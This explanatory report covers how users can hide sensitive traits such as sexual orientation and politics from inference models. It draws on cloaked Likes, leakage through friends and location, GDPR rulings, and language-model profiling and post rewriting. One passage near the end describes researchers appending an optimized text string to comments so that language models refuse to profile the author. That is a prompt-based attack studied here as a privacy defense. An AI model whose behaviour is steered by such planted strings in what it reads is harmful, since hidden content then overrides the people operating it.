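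Whether robustness must reduce accuracy depends on the data. Below the limit in the 2022 theorem, it doesn't, but *Robust Classification Under $\ell_0$ Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (2021) finds other cases where the classifier has to trade one for the other. In practice, training a model to resist small changes often makes it less accurate on unaltered data, according to *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026). One explanation it cites is that some features predict well but are easy to disturb. A Like for *Wicked* is an example of such a feature.

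### Why some hiding can help the model-builder

The model-builder may be better off when hiding takes moderate effort than when nobody can hide. On average, gay men whom the model flags must hide 10.9 Likes to escape the flag, while wrongly flagged straight men must hide 3.2. If everyone gives up after a few Likes, a larger share of the straight men should escape, so the men who stay flagged should more often be gay.

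This is an inference from published averages, and it needs an assumption about how the numbers vary between users. Suppose that each Like a flagged man hides has the same chance of being the one that frees him, about 9% for gay men and 32% for straight men, which gives the right averages. Starting from the earlier estimate of 32 gay and 68 straight men flagged out of 1,000:

| Most Likes anyone will hide | Gay men still flagged | Straight men still flagged | Share of flagged men who are gay | Men classified correctly |
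|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 68 | 32% | 91.8% |
| 3 | 24 | 22 | 52% | 95.6% |
| 5 | 20 | 10 | 66% | 96.4% |
| 10 | 12 | 2 | 89% | 96.5% |
| No limit | 0 | 0 | – | 95.4% |

An advertiser who pays for each flagged man might prefer the third row to the first, since two thirds of the adverts would reach gay men. A platform could push users towards that outcome by limiting each of them to five cloaked Likes, or by making the tool tedious to use.

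The averages don't guarantee this pattern. If 24 of the 32 gay men had to hide one Like and the other eight had to hide about 41, the average would still be about 11. Hiding one Like would then stop the model from flagging most of the gay men, and only about 15% of the men it still flagged would be gay. That seems unlikely because the model tends to score true positives higher, but only the figures for individual users can rule it out. Chen and colleagues must have calculated these figures before averaging them. Counting how many true and false positives had to hide one Like, two Likes and so on would make the assumption behind the table unnecessary.

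The table also assumes that gay and straight men are equally willing to hide. If gay men hide up to ten Likes because they have more to lose, and straight men stop at three, about 36% of flagged men are gay. If straight men hide nothing, the share falls to about 15%. Testing this would take an experiment in which people whose trait the researchers already know use a working cloaking tool. For some traits, true positives should be able to escape the flag more easily than false positives. For example, false positives for a high IQ had to hide more Likes than true positives did.

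Even if the pattern holds, the model-builder could get some of the same benefit by raising the threshold. Under the bell-curve assumption, flagging only the top 30 men would find about 15 gay men, compared with about 20 among the 30 men who remain in the table when everyone hides up to five Likes. If that gap is real, the robust score ranks people better than the ordinary score. This is plausible, since a flag based on two Likes is more likely to be a fluke than one based on twenty. But the two estimates use different assumptions, which could explain the whole gap.

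### Users who push back

Users can also punish a model-builder for replying too aggressively. *Understanding Model Selection For Learning In Strategic Environments* (2024) analyses users who don't want a model to use certain features. If the model uses them anyway, some users replace their data with random noise. When enough users do this, the model-builder does better with a simpler model that omits those features.

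For a yes-or-no trait, a short calculation gives the tipping point. Let $a$ be the accuracy of the full model on honest data, $b$ the accuracy of the simpler model, and $\alpha$ the share of users who would respond with noise. The full model can only guess about those users, so the simpler one wins if

$$b>(1-\alpha)\,a+\frac{\alpha}{2},\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad \alpha>\frac{a-b}{a-\frac12}$$

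With accuracies of 90% and 85%, the full model loses once more than one user in eight sends noise.

Leaving the platform is a weaker threat because, as Chen and colleagues note, some firms have become so hard to do without that opting out has serious social consequences. They also argue that a firm might gain by offering control, since the option could please customers even if few of them used it. In 2014 Facebook introduced "Why am I seeing this ad?", which gives a partial explanation and lets users hide whole categories of information from ad targeting, but doesn't tell them which Likes to hide.

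### What EU law says about inferred traits

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, limits the model-builder more directly. Article 9 prohibits processing personal data that reveal political opinions or religious beliefs, or that concern a person's sex life or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent and data that the person has "manifestly made public". Article 9 does not list being single or having a high IQ as protected traits.

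The text doesn't explicitly say whether a guess counts, but the EU's Court of Justice has read it broadly. In *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (August 2022), a Lithuanian ethics commission published officials' declarations of interests online, including the names of their partners. The Court held that Article 9 applied because a reader could work out an official's sexual orientation from the partner's name. In *Lindenapotheke* (October 2024), it held that orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data even if the medicines are probably, but not certainly, for the customer.

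The ruling closest to Likes is *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (July 2023), which concerned Facebook's collection of data about its users' activity on other websites and apps. The Court said the prohibition applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. The 68 straight men the model wrongly flags therefore have as good a claim to protection as the 32 gay ones. The Court also said that people who press a Like button on another website make that information public only if they have knowingly chosen settings that show it to an unlimited number of people.

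The privacy campaigner Max Schrems mentioned at a public panel discussion that he was gay. In *Schrems v Meta* (October 2024), the Court held that this did not allow Facebook to use other data about his sexual orientation, gathered outside the platform, to personalise adverts.

None of these rulings sets a minimum probability, so it's unclear whether a single Like for a musical would count as data about sexual orientation. A score from a model trained to find gay men is a much clearer case, since the model's purpose is to estimate sexual orientation. The same reasoning should apply to a model that uses cloaking as evidence. The EU's Digital Services Act also forbids online platforms from showing people adverts that rely on profiling with Article 9 data, even with their consent.

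Under Article 21 of the GDPR, people can object at any time to being profiled for direct marketing, without giving a reason, and the company must stop. For other profiling that a company justifies by its own legitimate interests, the person has to give reasons related to their situation, and the company can carry on if it shows compelling grounds that override the person's interests. If the company relies on consent instead, the person can withdraw it.

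Objecting has an advantage over hiding because Daniel wouldn't need to know which Likes give him away, and the platform couldn't get around his objection by lowering its threshold or spreading out its model's weights. But he would have to trust the platform to comply, and the law gives little help to someone whose government is doing the inferring. A separate EU directive covers police work, and countries outside the EU have their own rules.

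In 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on October 21, 2026 that the member states had agreed on their negotiating position. That position keeps the existing definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Negotiations with the European Parliament come next, and a November 17 article listed on *Digitaler Omnibus*, a topic page of the German news site netzpolitik.org, still described the changes as planned. Articles 9 and 21 therefore remain in force unchanged.

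The proposal most relevant to inferred traits is an exception for sensitive data that are "incidental or residual" in developing or operating an AI system. *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, a spring 2026 slide deck, records a request to clarify the exception's scope. It would be hard to describe a model built to infer sexual orientation as using such data incidentally. A general model trained on everyone's Likes might qualify more easily, even if it learned the same patterns. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) describes the Council's position as weakening data protection and opening personal data to AI training. In *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, welcomed an earlier Council draft for removing several of the most dangerous changes but still called for rejecting the package.

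## What changes when only part of the evidence can be hidden?

A model-builder who can't use someone's Likes still has other data. Daniel, the invented user from earlier, can cloak his Like for *Wicked*, but not the pages he will Like next year, what his friends reveal about him, or the city he lives in.

Call the visible data $V$ and the trait $T$. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a user has the trait in the form of odds, which are the chance of having it divided by the chance of not having it:

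$$\frac{\Pr(T\mid V)}{\Pr(\text{not }T\mid V)}=\frac{\Pr(T)}{\Pr(\text{not }T)}\times\frac{\Pr(V\mid T)}{\Pr(V\mid \text{not }T)}$$

The hidden data don't appear in this formula. Even if the model-builder learns nothing from them, not even that someone hid something, the model can still make every inference that $V$ supports.

The base rate for gay men in the larger Facebook sample is 4.6%, which is odds of 0.048, or about 1 to 21. If a man shows one clue that is five times as likely among gay men as among other men, his odds of being gay rise to 0.24, or a chance of about 19%. Two independent clues of that strength multiply the odds by 25, raising his chance to about 55%. If the clues overlap, the second adds less.

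### A clue that stands in for a hidden Like

A clue can be that strong even if it seems unrelated to sexual orientation. In the earlier invented example, 10% of gay men and 1% of straight men Like *Wicked*. Suppose phone location data also place 80% of the men who Like it, and 1% of other men, at a theatre showing it, regardless of their orientation. The theatre visit then appears in the data of about 8.9% of gay men and 1.8% of straight men, making it about five times as common among gay men.

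| What everyone hides | Chance that a man with both the Like and the visit is gay |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 33% |
| The visit | 33% |
| The Like | 19% |
| Both | 4.6% |

Hiding the visit alone achieves nothing, because the Like already contains all the information in the visit. Hiding the Like alone helps much less than it did when there was no other trace, because of leakage, where the data people still show reveal something about the data they hide. In this example, a man with the theatre visit in his data has a 53% chance of having the Like.

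If Daniel were the only person hiding the Like, he would do better. The model would treat him as a man who doesn't Like the musical, and in this example a theatre visit by such a man is not evidence of the trait. The 19% applies once the model-builder stops relying on Likes and uses location data instead.

### A floor under the score

When users could hide everything freely, a model that didn't flag an empty profile couldn't flag anyone. But when some data can't be hidden, everyone with the same visible data forms a group with its own base rate, and the model-builder can decide about each group separately.

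Suppose each of two independent clues appears in the data of half of gay men and a tenth of straight men. Out of 1,000 men:

| Visible clues | Gay | Straight | Share who are gay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 11.5 | 9.5 | 55% |
| One | 23 | 172 | 12% |
| Neither | 11.5 | 773 | 1.5% |

If every man hides all his Likes, a model-builder who flags 100 men can choose those with both clues first, then fill the remaining places with men who have one. That finds about 21 gay men, compared with about 32 for the full model when nobody hides and four or five for random guessing. If both clues were as rare as the theatre visit, flagging 100 men would find only about 10 gay men, though the few men with a clue would be just as exposed as before.

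In the group with both clues, most men are gay, so even a model-builder trying to minimize mistakes would flag everyone in it who shows nothing else. Hiding more Likes can't help these men, who would need to show evidence against the trait instead.

Daniel's score has the same floor. A clue that is five times likelier among gay men adds about 1.6 to his score, assuming it is independent of his Likes. One clue raises his score from 2.5 to 4.1, so he has to hide three Likes (*Wicked*, Mac Cosmetics and Britney Spears) instead of one to get below the cutoff of 1.3. With two clues he starts at 5.7, and if he hides every Like that counts towards the trait, leaving only Shaq visible, he still scores 2.5, the same as before the model had any clues.

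### Likes the user has not made yet

Cloaking a Like does not hide the Likes a user adds later. Goethals and colleagues measured how quickly those new Likes undo the protection. Their study appeared in *Big Data* in 2025, but the figures here come from the 2023 preprint.

The Facebook data have no dates, so the researchers simulated the passage of time. They deleted a random half of each user's Likes, trained a model for each trait on two thirds of the users, and applied it to the rest. Each model flagged anyone whose score was high enough to be in the top 5% of the training group. The researchers cloaked flagged users' Likes until each user's score fell below the cutoff, then put the deleted Likes back a few at a time, as if the user had just made them. They counted only people whom the model would flag at both the start and the end without cloaking, which excluded anyone who would have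 dropped out of the flagged group anyway.

The researchers compared two ways of hiding. A user can hide the evidence counterfactual, which is the smallest set of Likes that removes the flag, or hide whole metafeatures, which are groups of related Likes. The researchers built the groups with non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes each user's Likes as a mixture of typical bundles. They made 50 bundles and put each of the 115,326 pages into the one where it had the highest weight, which gives about 2,300 pages per group. Under the second method, a user hides every Like in any group that contains part of the evidence counterfactual, and the tool also hides any new Like that falls into one of those groups.

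The paper follows a user called John, whom the model flags as a Republican. When half of his Likes are kept, he has 88, and his evidence counterfactual consists of the pages "Conservative" and "Chick-fil-A". "Conservative" belongs to a group about right-wing politics that also includes Sarah Palin and Fox News, while "Chick-fil-A" belongs to a group about Christianity.

| | John with 88 Likes | John with 175 Likes |
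|---|---|---|
| Cutoff | 0.148 | 0.194 |
| Score if he hides nothing | 0.161 | 0.260 |
| Score if he hides the two Likes | 0.140 | 0.225 |
| Score if he hides the two metafeatures | 0.120 | 0.126 |

The cutoff rises because everyone else has more Likes too, which raises the scores of the top 5%. John's score rises faster. Hiding two Likes initially put him just under the cutoff, but his 87 new Likes include Sarah Palin, the Tea Party Patriots and Pro-Life Rocks, so the model flags him again. If he hides the metafeatures, the tool also hides these pages as he Likes them, and his score hardly changes.

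John's case is typical. Among users flagged as male who hid single Likes, 57.6% were still protected after making 10% new Likes, but only 21.5% were once their profiles had doubled. Among those who hid metafeatures, 86.6% were still protected after their profiles had doubled. More than 80% of the people flagged as Republicans were also flagged again after hiding single Likes. The pattern was similar for women and Democrats. Cloaking lasted longer for sexual orientation, especially for women flagged as lesbian, though hiding metafeatures still worked better than hiding single Likes.

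Hiding more single Likes than necessary gave users more protection at first, but that protection also wore off quickly. The evidence counterfactual leaves people only just below the cutoff, so the researchers tested a wider margin by having users hide enough single Likes to get out of the top 10%, while the model still flagged only the top 5%. Protection from hiding metafeatures seems to last because it also covers some of the Likes that users make later.

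Hiding Likes by Facebook's own page categories, such as "Public Figure" and "Musician/Band", would be easier for users to understand, but it protected people less than hiding by the computed groups, even though it hid more pages on average. For a very small number of women flagged as lesbian, hiding metafeatures worked worse than hiding single Likes, even before they had Liked anything new. In a linear model, this can happen only if the extra hidden pages, taken together, counted against the trait, as Shaq does for Daniel.

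Single-Like cloaking also wore off faster for true positives than for false positives, presumably because people who have the trait keep Liking pages that point to it. Over time, this adds to the benefit a model-builder can get from limited hiding. With metafeatures, the difference between the two groups almost disappeared.

The Likes have no dates, which limits how far these results apply. Each user's "new" Likes are a random half of the same collection, so they match the user's old tastes as closely as possible. Real tastes change, which might make cloaking last longer, or make it fail sooner if an election prompts someone to Like ten political pages in a month. The data also don't show whether doubling a profile takes one year or ten. The simulation may also overstate how well metafeatures work, because every page that a user Likes later is already in the table. A platform would have to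 assign each new page to a group before it could hide the page, and might do that badly.

### What wider cloaking costs

Hiding two Likes leaves John with 173 of his 175. It's less clear how many he has to hide to conceal the metafeatures, because the preprint's counts don't agree. It gives 149 visible Likes in one place, which means he hides 26, but 29 newly hidden pages in another, which would be in addition to the 16 he hid at the start. He therefore hides between 15% and 26% of his Likes to avoid one inference.

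Some of those Likes also reveal things that John might want the platform to know. To measure how much of this information cloaking removes, Goethals and colleagues trained models to predict the "Big Five" personality traits (extraversion, openness, neuroticism, agreeableness and conscientiousness) from the Likes of 137,529 users who had taken a personality test. They then checked how closely the predictions matched the test scores when users cloaked their gender, politics or sexual orientation.

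Both methods made predictions worse, and on average cloaking metafeatures did more damage than cloaking single Likes. Cloaking gender had the largest effect, followed by politics. Most of the losses looked fairly small, but the researchers can't tell how much a small loss in accuracy matters to a user, and personality scores are only a stand-in for the music, news or adverts that a platform would choose.

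Hiding metafeatures protects a user for longer than hiding individual pages, but the user has to give up more. It is also riskier if the platform uses the cloaking itself as evidence, since a user who hides every page about right-wing politics and Christianity reveals more than one who hides two pages.

### What friends reveal

A user's friends create another kind of visible data, which the user can't hide without their help. *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon* (Sarigol, Garcia and Schweitzer, 2014) tested how well a social network could infer a person's sexual orientation from their friends alone. The study used 3.4 million public profiles from Friendster, a social network that was popular before Facebook. Its users could state whether they were interested in dating men, women or both.

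The researchers took the 1,027,400 users who had stated an interest, hid the answers of a random share of them, and trained a program on the rest. To classify a user with a hidden answer, the program used information about the user's friends, friends of friends, and people one step further away. This included the number of people of each gender, relationship status and orientation.

The risk fell unevenly among gay women, who were about 2% of the users. The program found only 2% to 4% of them, but up to 60% of the women it classified as gay really were. Raising the probability from 2% to 60% takes evidence about 70 times as likely among gay women as among everyone else. Hiding Likes would be nearly pointless for the few gay women it found, since their friends alone make it more likely than not that they are gay, but it could still have helped the other 96% or more, who did not stand out in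 this way.

The result also depended on how many other people disclosed their orientation. For gay women, the program's precision (the share of its positive classifications that were right) rose above the base rate only when more than 30% of users had done so. *Complex Privacy in Online Social Networks*, Garcia's lecture slides on this and later work, reports that predictions about people who had not yet joined Friendster improve as the network grows and as its users disclose more. A user's privacy therefore depends partly on other people's choices, and a firm can also learn from other users which clues go with a trait.

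Homophily, the tendency of similar people to be friends, was only modest on Friendster, but that is apparently enough to expose a few people. About 30% of friendships were between people in the same class, defined by gender and stated interest. If people had made friends at random, the figure would still have been roughly 21%, because more than half of the users were in the two large classes for people who stated no interest.

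People who actually keep their orientation secret are missing from this test, as they were from the Facebook studies. Friendster shut down years ago, and Sarigol and colleagues don't claim that it or any other network built such profiles.

Data about a user's friends can also stand in for facts that the user never gives. Garcia, Goel and colleagues (2018), in *Collective aspects of privacy in the Twitter social network*, tried to work out where people lived before they had joined Twitter. They guessed the city where most of a person's friends lived, counting only friends who had joined earlier and had used Twitter's phone app, which they took to mean that the friends had shared their contact lists. The median error was 68.7 km, compared with 6,308.9 km for guesses based on random users, and 32% of the guesses named the right city. The guesses were better for people with more such friends.

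A friend can also give an outsider access to a user's own profile. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained Facebook data through an app that collected the profiles of people who installed it and their friends. *Detrimental network effects in privacy* estimates that the reported 270,000 installations were enough to expose 68 million profiles, about 250 per installation. This is close to the 70.6 million US accounts that Facebook later reported. Cloaking wouldn't help against such an app, because it affects only the platform's own inferences.

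### How far friends can replace a person's own data

In *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2017) estimated how often an ideal program could guess the next word a Twitter user would write. They used about 31 million posts by 927 users and the 15 people each of them mentioned most. With the user's own past posts and those of an unlimited number of contacts, the limit was 64.0%. With only the contacts' posts, it was 60.8%, or 95% as high. Posts from eight or nine contacts were about as informative as the user's own. Bagrow and colleagues conclude that a platform could in principle profile someone who has deleted their account.

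The 95% overstates what friends in particular reveal. The researchers also tried posts by people with no connection to the user, and these reached a limit of 51.2%, since everyone uses common phrases and many people discuss the same news. Unconnected people therefore provide 80% of the achievable accuracy. Friends provide 9.6 of the remaining 12.8 points, or three quarters. That is still a lot, but the experiment tested predicting someone's next word, which is a different task from guessing whether they are gay.

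Visiting the same places as other people can also reveal information about a person. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review, describes a study of nearly 6,000 active Twitter users that compared friends with strangers who happened to visit the same places. Friends were generally more informative, but enough of these strangers could be more informative than a few friends. Leaving a friend list empty therefore doesn't remove the information in a person's movements.

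Users often cannot switch off the use of such facts. When *Performing Platform Governance* examined Facebook's privacy controls, people could opt out of some advertising categories, such as employer or relationship status, but not of adverts targeted by age, gender or location. Likes are also only one of several ways to infer sexual orientation. The systematic review *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?* found seven studies that tried to infer it, using friendship networks, check-ins and images from a dating site as well as Likes.

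A phone combines many of these sources. In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026), users judged 48.8% of an AI system's inferences about them completely accurate, 16.7% somewhat accurate, and 30.9% wrong to some degree. These percentages would be more informative if compared with the accuracy of guesses that are true of most people. People's writing is another source, now that language models can read it.

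### Removing a category from the menu

In 2022, Facebook stopped letting advertisers choose audiences by categories related to health, race, politics, religion or sexual orientation. It removed "Gay Pride", "Islamic Calendar" and "Lung Cancer Awareness", among others. It also removed "Hispanic Culture", but the news organisation The Markup found that "Spanish Language" was still available.

This change removed labels but not the evidence. $V$ in the odds formula stays the same because every Like is still in the data. Suppose a theatre pays Facebook to show an advert for a drag show to the people most likely to click on it. The system learns from the first clicks that people who Like *Wicked* and Britney Spears respond well, and shows the advert to more of them. The advert then reaches much the same audience that a model trained to find gay men would pick, even though no one named the trait.

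Switching off a category on one's own account has the same weakness. According to the fine print in Facebook's controls, quoted in *Performing Platform Governance*, opting out doesn't affect whether the company can use the same information to put the user in other categories or "otherwise help us personalize your ads".

Deleting a sensitive column from a dataset doesn't work either. *Taipan* (2026), a paper on inferring traits from network data, explains that personal characteristics help predict one another and that people with similar characteristics tend to be connected. Someone who receives the cleaned data can therefore often fill in the missing column.

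Now that the categories are gone, an advertiser with no model of its own can no longer tick a box to leave a group out, as some did when advertising housing. But climate activists and medical researchers complained that they could no longer reach the people they wanted to. Goethals and colleagues argue that a platform that went further and banned every page that helps to predict a sensitive trait would have to ban an unreasonable number of harmless ones. It would also be deciding for people who don't mind the inference, such as a gay man who would be glad to hear about the drag show. They prefer to let each user cloak the evidence that matters in their own case.

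### When partial hiding is enough

Whether the visible data defeat a user depends on how sure the model-builder needs to be. A user can escape by hiding the rest only if the visible data multiply the odds by less than the odds at the cutoff divided by the odds at the base rate. For a base rate of 4.6%:

| The model flags anyone whose chance is at least | Hiding fails if the visible data are this many times likelier among people with the trait |
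|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1 |
| 15% | 3.7 |
| 50% | 21 |

Daniel's cutoff corresponds to about 15%. A man whose friends, movements and other visible data only double his odds can still escape an advertiser with that cutoff by hiding Likes. He has to keep hiding new ones as he makes them, which in practice means hiding metafeatures or returning to the tool regularly. A man with one clue of strength five must also leave some evidence against the trait visible. If he has two such clues, a single Like for a basketball player is not enough.

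A police force willing to investigate 19 straight men for every gay man would use the 5% cutoff. Almost any clue would then put a man above the cutoff, so hiding Likes would protect only men whose remaining data look completely ordinary. A man facing this cutoff would gain more from leaving fewer other traces, for example by turning off location records or keeping his contact list off the platform, but he can't control what his friends disclose about themselves.

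## Can users hide from a language model that reads what they write?

Daniel, the invented user, can cloak his Like for *Wicked*, but he may also have commented on a friend's photo that he cried through the second act. The inference models described so far ignore comments because their tables have columns only for pages. A language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to answer questions in ordinary language, can read that comment along with his posts and Likes and guess his orientation.

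### A reader with no table and no weights

To train a model that inferred traits from Likes, Kosinski and colleagues needed thousands of volunteers whose traits they already knew. A language model has already learned from other people's writing which habits, places and turns of phrase go with which traits, so anyone can paste in a person's writing and infer their traits without collecting such data. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) reports that models that can browse the web infer demographics from a username alone with "moderate to high accuracy".

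Users also have no table of phrases to avoid, and no phrase has a fixed weight, because its meaning depends on the text around it. *QuasiLeak-Bench* (2026) gives the example of a guest who asks a host for a juice box by the bed, a fridge that stays cold, and meals with the carbohydrates listed in grams. Each request is ordinary, but together they suggest diabetes. The benchmark uses 5,000 invented messages to test whether a program can find such groups of clues before the writer sends the message. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the models the researchers prompted, scored 75 out of 100, while people working unaided scored 23.

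### How much language models can infer

In an early study, *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab, Mark Vero and colleagues showed that a language model needed only a single prompt to infer traits such as location, income and education from someone's posts. Later studies have tested longer histories, real users and traits that people never mention.

*LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could tell Democrats from Republicans by what they write about other subjects. The researchers took about 1,000 Reddit users from each side, identified by their popularity in a partisan forum, and collected up to 100 recent comments from each, leaving out that forum. GPT-4o read each user's comments one forum at a time, guessed a party and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers then classified each user by a majority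 vote among the model's most confident guesses.

This method reached an F1 score of 0.80 using only forums that weren't about politics. F1 combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of each group's members it finds, and guessing would score 0.5 here. Comments from a single forum gave only 0.61, so most of the advantage over guessing came from combining texts. The model was more confident about texts that contained words such as "Tesla" and "Taylor Swift". On Debate.org, where users state their party, the score for non-political debates was 0.69.

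GPT-4o only slightly outperformed older methods on single Reddit texts, scoring 0.62 against 0.58 for the best classifier trained for the task. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller language model, scored 0.53. The main advantage of GPT-4o is that it avoids the work of collecting data from people with known traits. The Reddit users were also active partisans, who may reveal their politics more often than people who prefer to keep them private.

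With a long enough history, even a simple method works well. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of using GPT-4o to infer the age and sex of 208 Reddit users from about 450 comments each, after removing comments that stated either trait. On the 143 users whom all three methods could handle, GPT-4o was right 94.8% of the time when it was simply given the whole history and asked. A more elaborate method that searched the history in several steps was right 82.2% of the time, and the paper's own method, which first turns the posts into a network of facts, 85.3%. The scoring was lenient on age, accepting near misses and suitable ranges.

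People reveal much less in a few minutes of activity. In *The Neighborhood* (2026), Yu, Simón and Wilson invited people to try a new social network on which all the other users were bots. Participants set up a profile and spent at least five minutes posting, commenting, liking and following. They learned only afterwards that a language model could profile them from this activity, and 218 of the 262 received a report from GPT-4o.

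The model got gender right for 78% of them, when always guessing "male" would have been right for about 52%. It got age right for 43%, which may be no better than a fixed guess, since about half of the participants in the researchers' pilot were in a single age band, 27 to 45. Some people had typed their region into their profile, so the model didn't always have to infer it. Reports on more active people tended to get better ratings, but the correlation was tiny (0.09) and did not hold for people with more than 25 actions, many of whom seemed to Like posts indiscriminately. Flooding a profile with random Likes might therefore confuse a language model, though the researchers didn't test this deliberately.

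None of these tests involves a rare trait. Suppose a language model correctly classified 80% of gay men and 80% of straight men. Out of 1,000 men, it would flag about 37 of the 46 gay men but also 191 straight men, so only 16% of the men it flagged would be gay, compared with 32% for the model based on Likes. A careful model-builder would act only on the model's most confident answers, but no study here shows how well that works for a trait with a base rate below 5%.

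### Deleting posts

Khan and colleagues' program cites the comments behind each inference, so a user can delete exactly those. It cited a median of 2.6% of a user's comments for age and 3.1% for sex, close to the 3% of Likes that flagged Facebook users had to hide. But deleting the cited comments worked much less well than cloaking.

Khan and colleagues started with inferences that were all correct, deleted the cited comments, rebuilt the profile from the rest and asked the model again. It was still right 73.3% of the time. When they deleted the same number of comments at random, it was right 88.3% of the time, so part of the drop comes from rerunning the procedure on slightly different data. The 73.3% also includes lucky guesses, since a model with no evidence would still guess a person's sex correctly about half the time. Even so, many inferences survived because other comments supported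 them. The researchers suggest repeating the process, so that each round reveals the next set of clues, but they tested only one round.

### Rewriting posts

A user can also keep a post and change its wording. Usually, one language model guesses the author's traits from the text and explains which details revealed them. Another model then edits those details, and the cycle repeats. *GRASP* (Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh, 2026) compares several versions of this method on invented comments. A strong model, GLM-5, infers eight traits, including age, occupation and income, and judges how much of the original meaning remains. The harder test set contains comments that reveal traits through context instead of explicit identifiers.

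| What happens to the comment | Traits inferred correctly | The same, harder comments | Meaning kept (1 = all) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62% | 78% | 1.00 |
| Microsoft's redaction tool masks personal details | 61% | 73% | 0.94 |
| A paraphrasing program rewords it | 54% | 71% | 0.85 |
| Qwen3 rewrites it | 45% | 52% | 0.87 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrites it | 37% | 45% | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrites it | 37% | 47% | 0.75 |
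| GRASP, at its best balance | 26% | 38% | 0.61 |
| GRASP, at its most private | 20% | 33% | 0.42 |

The last column is for the ordinary comments. Redaction hardly helps, because most of the clues are not names or addresses. Rewriting with a large model removes about two fifths of the correct inferences on either set and loses roughly a quarter of the meaning on the ordinary comments. GRASP, a small model trained for this task, removes more, but at its most private setting it loses over half the meaning. The result still reads smoothly, with a readability score of 0.98, so a user might not notice how much meaning is missing without comparing it with the original.

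Some traits are far easier to hide than others. At its best-balanced setting, GRASP cut the rate of correct inferences from 47% to 5% for location and from 58% to 7% for occupation, but the rate for income rose from 56% to 61%. Income has only a few possible answers, so a model can often guess it without much evidence.

Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, found similar limits when other models read the text. Their method picks out the words that a language model attends to most and passes them to the rewriting model, along with the steps of the attacker's reasoning. It lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on invented profiles from 71% to 34% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 68% to 35%. An earlier rewriting method lowered the two models' accuracy to 42% and 44%.

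All the rewriting results above come from invented text, and language models judged whether the rewrites kept the original meaning. The results also don't cover sexual orientation, religion or politics. A comment about a musical might be as easy to reword as a mention of a city, or the evidence of these traits might be spread across everything Daniel writes, as it seems to be for income.

### What is left of the game

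GRASP's training gives the rewriter much the same payoff as the privacy game gave the user, $-f(x')-c(x,x')$. If $t'$ is the rewritten comment, the small model learns to maximise

$$R(t')=0.9\,r_p(t')+0.1\,r_u(t')$$

Here $r_p$ is high when a reader makes few confident guesses about the author, and $r_u$ is high when the text is readable, keeps its meaning and adds nothing false. The penalty for changing the data is now the loss of meaning.

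However, users no longer know the classifier $f$. They can't tell which model will read a post, which traits it will try to infer, or what else it will have read. GRASP trains against a stand-in, a frozen copy of an earlier version of itself. When Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh penalised only the stand-in's correct guesses, the rewriter learned to disguise clues instead of removing them. GLM-5 still got 43% of the traits right on the harder comments, compared with 38% when training penalised every confident guess. A best response to one model can fail against another, so the rewriter needs to remove the information, which works against all of them.

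Yan and colleagues instead left the comment unchanged and added a short string of text that makes a language model refuse to answer questions about the author. Combined with rewriting, this cut accuracy from around 50% to below 5% on open models, whose internal probabilities anyone can inspect. The method needs those probabilities, so the researchers couldn't apply it to GPT-4o or Gemini, though strings made for one model also worked on some related models. The string doesn't remove any clues from the comment, and a model-builder who notices it can delete it.

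The best response is also much harder to compute than it was for Likes. A comment can be rewritten in endless ways and has no weights to sort, so the user has to search by trial and error, using a language model to suggest and check changes. Using the strongest models for this means sending the private text to another company first.

A user's own computer may be able to run a specially trained model. In *QuasiLeak-Bench*, the best untrained model that could run on a single consumer graphics card scored 24 out of 100. After training on 3,500 of the invented messages, a smaller model scored 80 on new messages of the same kind. GRASP also runs locally. Users can therefore run a model on their own writing before they post it, an advantage Facebook users lacked because nobody outside Facebook could run Facebook's model.

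Unlike cloaking a Like, rewriting changes what a person has said. Daniel could replace "I catch the 14 tram to the hospital for my night shift" with "I commute in the evening", which is true but vaguer. Buyers assumed the worst when Grossman's apple seller was vague, but a reader of Daniel's comment has no reason to, since most people are vague about their commute. Daniel could also lie, as some of Yu and colleagues' participants did by putting false details in their profiles. Lying is closer to the original game than to the one in which people can only withhold information.

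Several predictions still hold after these changes. In theory, people who can hide with no downside have no need to show anything, and GRASP's small model behaved this way during training. With no limit on length, it produced nearly empty comments, which scored high for privacy because they reveal nothing. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh had to require that each rewrite stay between half and twice the original length. Spreading the evidence over many small clues also still favours the model-builder, and a person with hundreds of comments is in a position like Felix's.

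Above all, any clues left visible still leak information, because they support the same odds whatever kind of model reads them. Small leaks also add up across many posts. Suppose that, after rewriting, a model reading one post could tell a Democrat from a Republican only 55% of the time. If its mistakes on different posts were independent, a majority vote over 101 posts would be right about 84% of the time. Posts by one person aren't independent, so the real figure would be lower. Still, the rewriting tests above used single comments or short invented profiles, so a user with years of posts would probably get less protection than those tests suggest.

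### Conversations with an assistant

Platforms can now read other writing besides posts. In most regions, Meta began using people's conversations with its AI assistant on December 16, 2025 to choose the posts and adverts they see. When the company announced the change in October, more than a billion people used the assistant each month. Meta treats a chat about a hobby the same way it treats a Like for a page about that hobby. If Daniel cloaked his Like for *Wicked* and then asked the assistant for tickets, he could therefore undo the effect of the cloaking.

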